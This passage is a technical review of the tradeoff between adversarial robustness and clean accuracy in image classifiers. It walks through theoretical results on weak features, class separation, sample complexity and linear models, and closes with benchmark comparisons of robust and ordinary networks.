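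Suppose there are 1,024 weak features with mean 0.1y. Each one alone predicts the wrong label 46% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or 1/32. The mean of this average is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, so the average has the wrong sign only 0.07% of the time. ℓ∞ noise of 0.1 can shift every weak feature enough to bring that mean to zero, and noise of 0.2 can reverse its sign. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so noise smaller than 1 cannot change its sign.

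| Classifier | Clean error | Error under noise of 0.1 | Error under noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0.07% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Strong feature alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average plus 0.0144 × strong feature | 0.03% | 36% | 99.8% |

The last classifier has the lowest possible clean error for this task, so unlimited training data would not remove the conflict. But when the noise is smaller than about 0.049, the average of the weak features has both a lower adversarial error and a lower clean error than the strong feature.

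More flexible classifiers do not help either. Under noise of 0.2, an attacked input with label +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. A clean input with label −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. The first case is 19 times as common as the second (0.95/0.05), so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit, since 19 × 5% = 95%.

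Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the resulting classifier depends on the training method. For weak features with means of at least 0.125, a support vector machine trained on the ordinary loss has clean accuracy above 99% and adversarial accuracy below 1%. Training on the adversarial loss gives 95% for both accuracies.

### Do separated classes remove the conflict?

If a linear boundary separates the training points, the maximum-margin classifier gets all of them right. It also has no adversarial training error for any ε below its margin, measured in the attacker's norm, so robustness and accuracy don't conflict on the training set.

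Yang and colleagues extended this reply to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose points from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves a point within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct.

They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. It was 0.74 for handwritten digits, 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.09 for house numbers and 0.18 for part of ImageNet, after they set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images. Each distance is more than twice the usual size of an attack, which is 0.1 for the digits and at most 0.031 for the others. They concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

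However, a sample from the task with weak features would pass the same test. Two inputs with 1,024 weak features almost always differ by more than 2.5 in at least one feature, and this very probably holds for every pair in a sample of 60,000. Robustness to noise of 0.2 requires a distance of only 0.4. Separation in a data set therefore shows that some robust classifier gets those points right, but there may be no robust classifier that also works on new points. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the population.

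When the classes overlap smoothly, robustness can move the boundary only a limited distance, as Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compare the boundary that minimises adversarial error at ε among all binary classifiers with the one that minimises clean error. Within any bounded region, the two are at most a constant times ε apart if the clean-error boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners.

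An example with one input x shows why. Near x = 0, let the density of label A, weighted by its frequency, be 1 − 3x, and let that of label B be 1 + x. Switching from A to B at x = 0, where the densities are equal, gives the lowest clean error. If the classifier switches at t, then under adversarial noise of size ε it misclassifies A's points above t − ε and B's points below t + ε. The error under noise is lowest when A's density at t − ε equals B's density at t + ε, which gives t = ε/2. At ε = 0.1 the boundary moves by 0.05, and the clean error rises by only half a percentage point.

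The theorem requires continuous densities, so it does not cover the strong feature, which takes only two values. The constant can grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. With finite data, the number of training points the proof requires grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d), which is 10³⁰ points for ε = 0.1 and 20 inputs.

### How much more data does robustness need?

Even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, it can be harder to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies inputs of the form yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).

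A simple learner uses the average of yᵢxᵢ over n training points as its weight vector w. Each coordinate of w then differs from the corresponding coordinate of θ by about σ/√n.

1. On a new point, the signed score has a mean of about d. With a single training point, its standard deviation is about σ²√d, which is a small constant times d. One training point is therefore enough for a clean error of 1%.
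2. ℓ∞ noise of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is at most about εd(1 + σ/√n). For this to stay well below d, εσ/√n must be small, so n must be at least a constant times ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, the expected adversarial error is close to one half. In the proof, with so few training points, every coordinate of the best available estimate of θ is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract that estimate from inputs labelled +1 and add it to inputs labelled −1. After the attack, the learner cannot tell the labels apart.

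This result concerns the amount of data needed. It does not imply that clean accuracy and robustness conflict in the population, because w = θ has both low clean error and low adversarial error. The extra data required is also modest at realistic image sizes. Ignoring constants, ε²√d at ε = 0.25 is 3.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 24 for a large photograph.

The penalty also depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more points to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 removes any ℓ∞ noise smaller than 1, so one training point is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to networks that classify them greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant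 difference on CIFAR-10.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly for digits, but lowered it with the full training sets. This pattern fits both sides of the argument. When data are scarce, the gap between training and test accuracy is large, so a method that enforces larger margins can gain more by narrowing the gap than it loses in training accuracy. When data are plentiful, there is less of a gap to narrow, and ignoring weak but useful features still lowers accuracy.

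### Clean error and boundary error

Adversarial error is the clean error plus the boundary error, the fraction of points that a classifier gets right but an attacker can push across the boundary. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) calculated both parts exactly for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, in the limit where the input dimension d and the number of training points n grow in a fixed ratio.

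They found that aligning the weights better with the true rule lowers the clean error but raises the boundary error. Two examples with ℓ2 noise of 0.2 show that this can happen without any real conflict between accuracy and robustness. In the first, every input has variance 1 and the true rule is linear. In the second, the label is the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ has standard deviation 1 and x₂ has standard deviation 0.1, so both inputs affect the label equally.

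| Inputs | Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | True rule | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| | Weights 18° away from the true rule | 10.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Unequal variances | True rule, x₁ + 10x₂ | 0% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| | x₁ alone | 25.0% | 8.6% | 33.6% |

With equal variances, 15.9% of the points lie within 0.2 of the boundary, whatever its direction. The true rule has a higher boundary error only because it classifies all of those points correctly before the attack, and its adversarial error is still lower. With unequal variances, the true rule relies on an input that small noise can overwhelm, so low ordinary error does conflict with low adversarial error.

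As n/d grows, adversarial and ordinary training reach the same errors if all features have the same variance and matter equally. If some features are more robust than others, protecting the less robust ones raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error, and their sum falls for small enough attacks. If an attack is confined to directions that do not affect the true label, the classifier can ignore those directions without losing accuracy.

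The true rule's adversarial errors in the table all come from perturbations that change the true label, so it is debatable whether they are mistakes. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) count only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. For ℓ2 noise, this restriction multiplies the effective size of the attack by the sine of the angle between the weights and the true rule. The error of the classifier 18° from the true rule falls from 19.8% to about 13%. The true rule's error falls to zero, so the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy disappears in both examples.

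As the amount of data increases, this restricted error falls faster than the ordinary adversarial error. It does not reach zero at any fixed ratio n/d, because the learned weights never match the true rule exactly. The restriction also does not help in the task with weak features, where even the best clean classifier makes mistakes because the input does not determine the label.

The loss of ordinary accuracy can persist with unlimited data or in high dimensions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) covers simplified transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input. Outside one special case, adversarial training leaves their clean error above the minimum by a constant, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar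 gap between clean and worst-case performance in linear regression. This gap does not vanish as the dimension grows, but it does if the model only has to withstand most perturbations instead of all.

### Smaller Jacobians and scarce data

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the Jacobian penalty to the gap in adversarial loss. To first order, ℓ2 noise of size ε raises the loss by at most εL‖J‖_F, where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores (at most √2 for cross-entropy). Since a ≤ ½ + ½a² for any real a, this bound is at most ½ε + ½εL²‖J‖_F². Training with a squared Jacobian penalty therefore minimises an upper bound on the linearised adversarial loss, though not on the true one.

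They then bound the difference between the population and training values of this penalised loss. The bound shrinks with the average Jacobian norm on the training points, but it also contains √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. Their experiment had about 109,000 weights, 1,000 training images and an average squared norm of 3.1. With these values, one complexity term alone is about 390, even for images of length 1, while guessing evenly among ten labels gives a loss of only 2.3. The bound therefore gives a reason to reduce the Jacobian norm but is too loose to explain the measured error.

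The experiment itself is more informative. It used handwritten digits and a 20-step PGD attack with ℓ2 noise of 0.5.

| Penalty strength | Average ‖J‖_F² | Clean test accuracy | Clean gap (points) | Adversarial test accuracy | Adversarial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 89.5% | 10.5 | 69.2% | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3% | 6.7 | 86.7% | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6% | 5.8 | 87.6% | 11.3 |

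Ordinary and adversarial accuracy both rose, as we would expect with so few images. Adversarial test accuracy rose by 18 points, and accuracy on attacked training images rose by almost as much, so the gap between them barely changed. Wu and Li did not use AutoAttack, so gradient masking could account for part of the measured gain.

### What robust networks lose in practice

For large image networks trained on full data sets, robustness to adversarial noise substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison uses only pairs with exactly the same architecture.

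| Images | Noise | Robust networks | Average difference in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 |

These differences are not purely the effect of training for robustness. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources, so the two networks in a pair may also differ in their training data and settings. The networks date from 2024 or earlier. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5% on clean images.

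Training for adversarial robustness does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES raised a digit classifier's adversarial accuracy from 86.0% to 98.7% at ε = 0.1, and its clean accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training.

The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends partly on the training method. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a method that raised a 50-layer network's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.0% with standard adversarial training to 65.5%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES on CIFAR-10. This shrank the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points, mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on the attacked test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

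Work by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that larger data sets might help. The broadest recent comparison, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), does not test this directly, because none of its attacks uses the model's gradient to find the worst perturbation. The attacks were random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style or objects. Across 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%.
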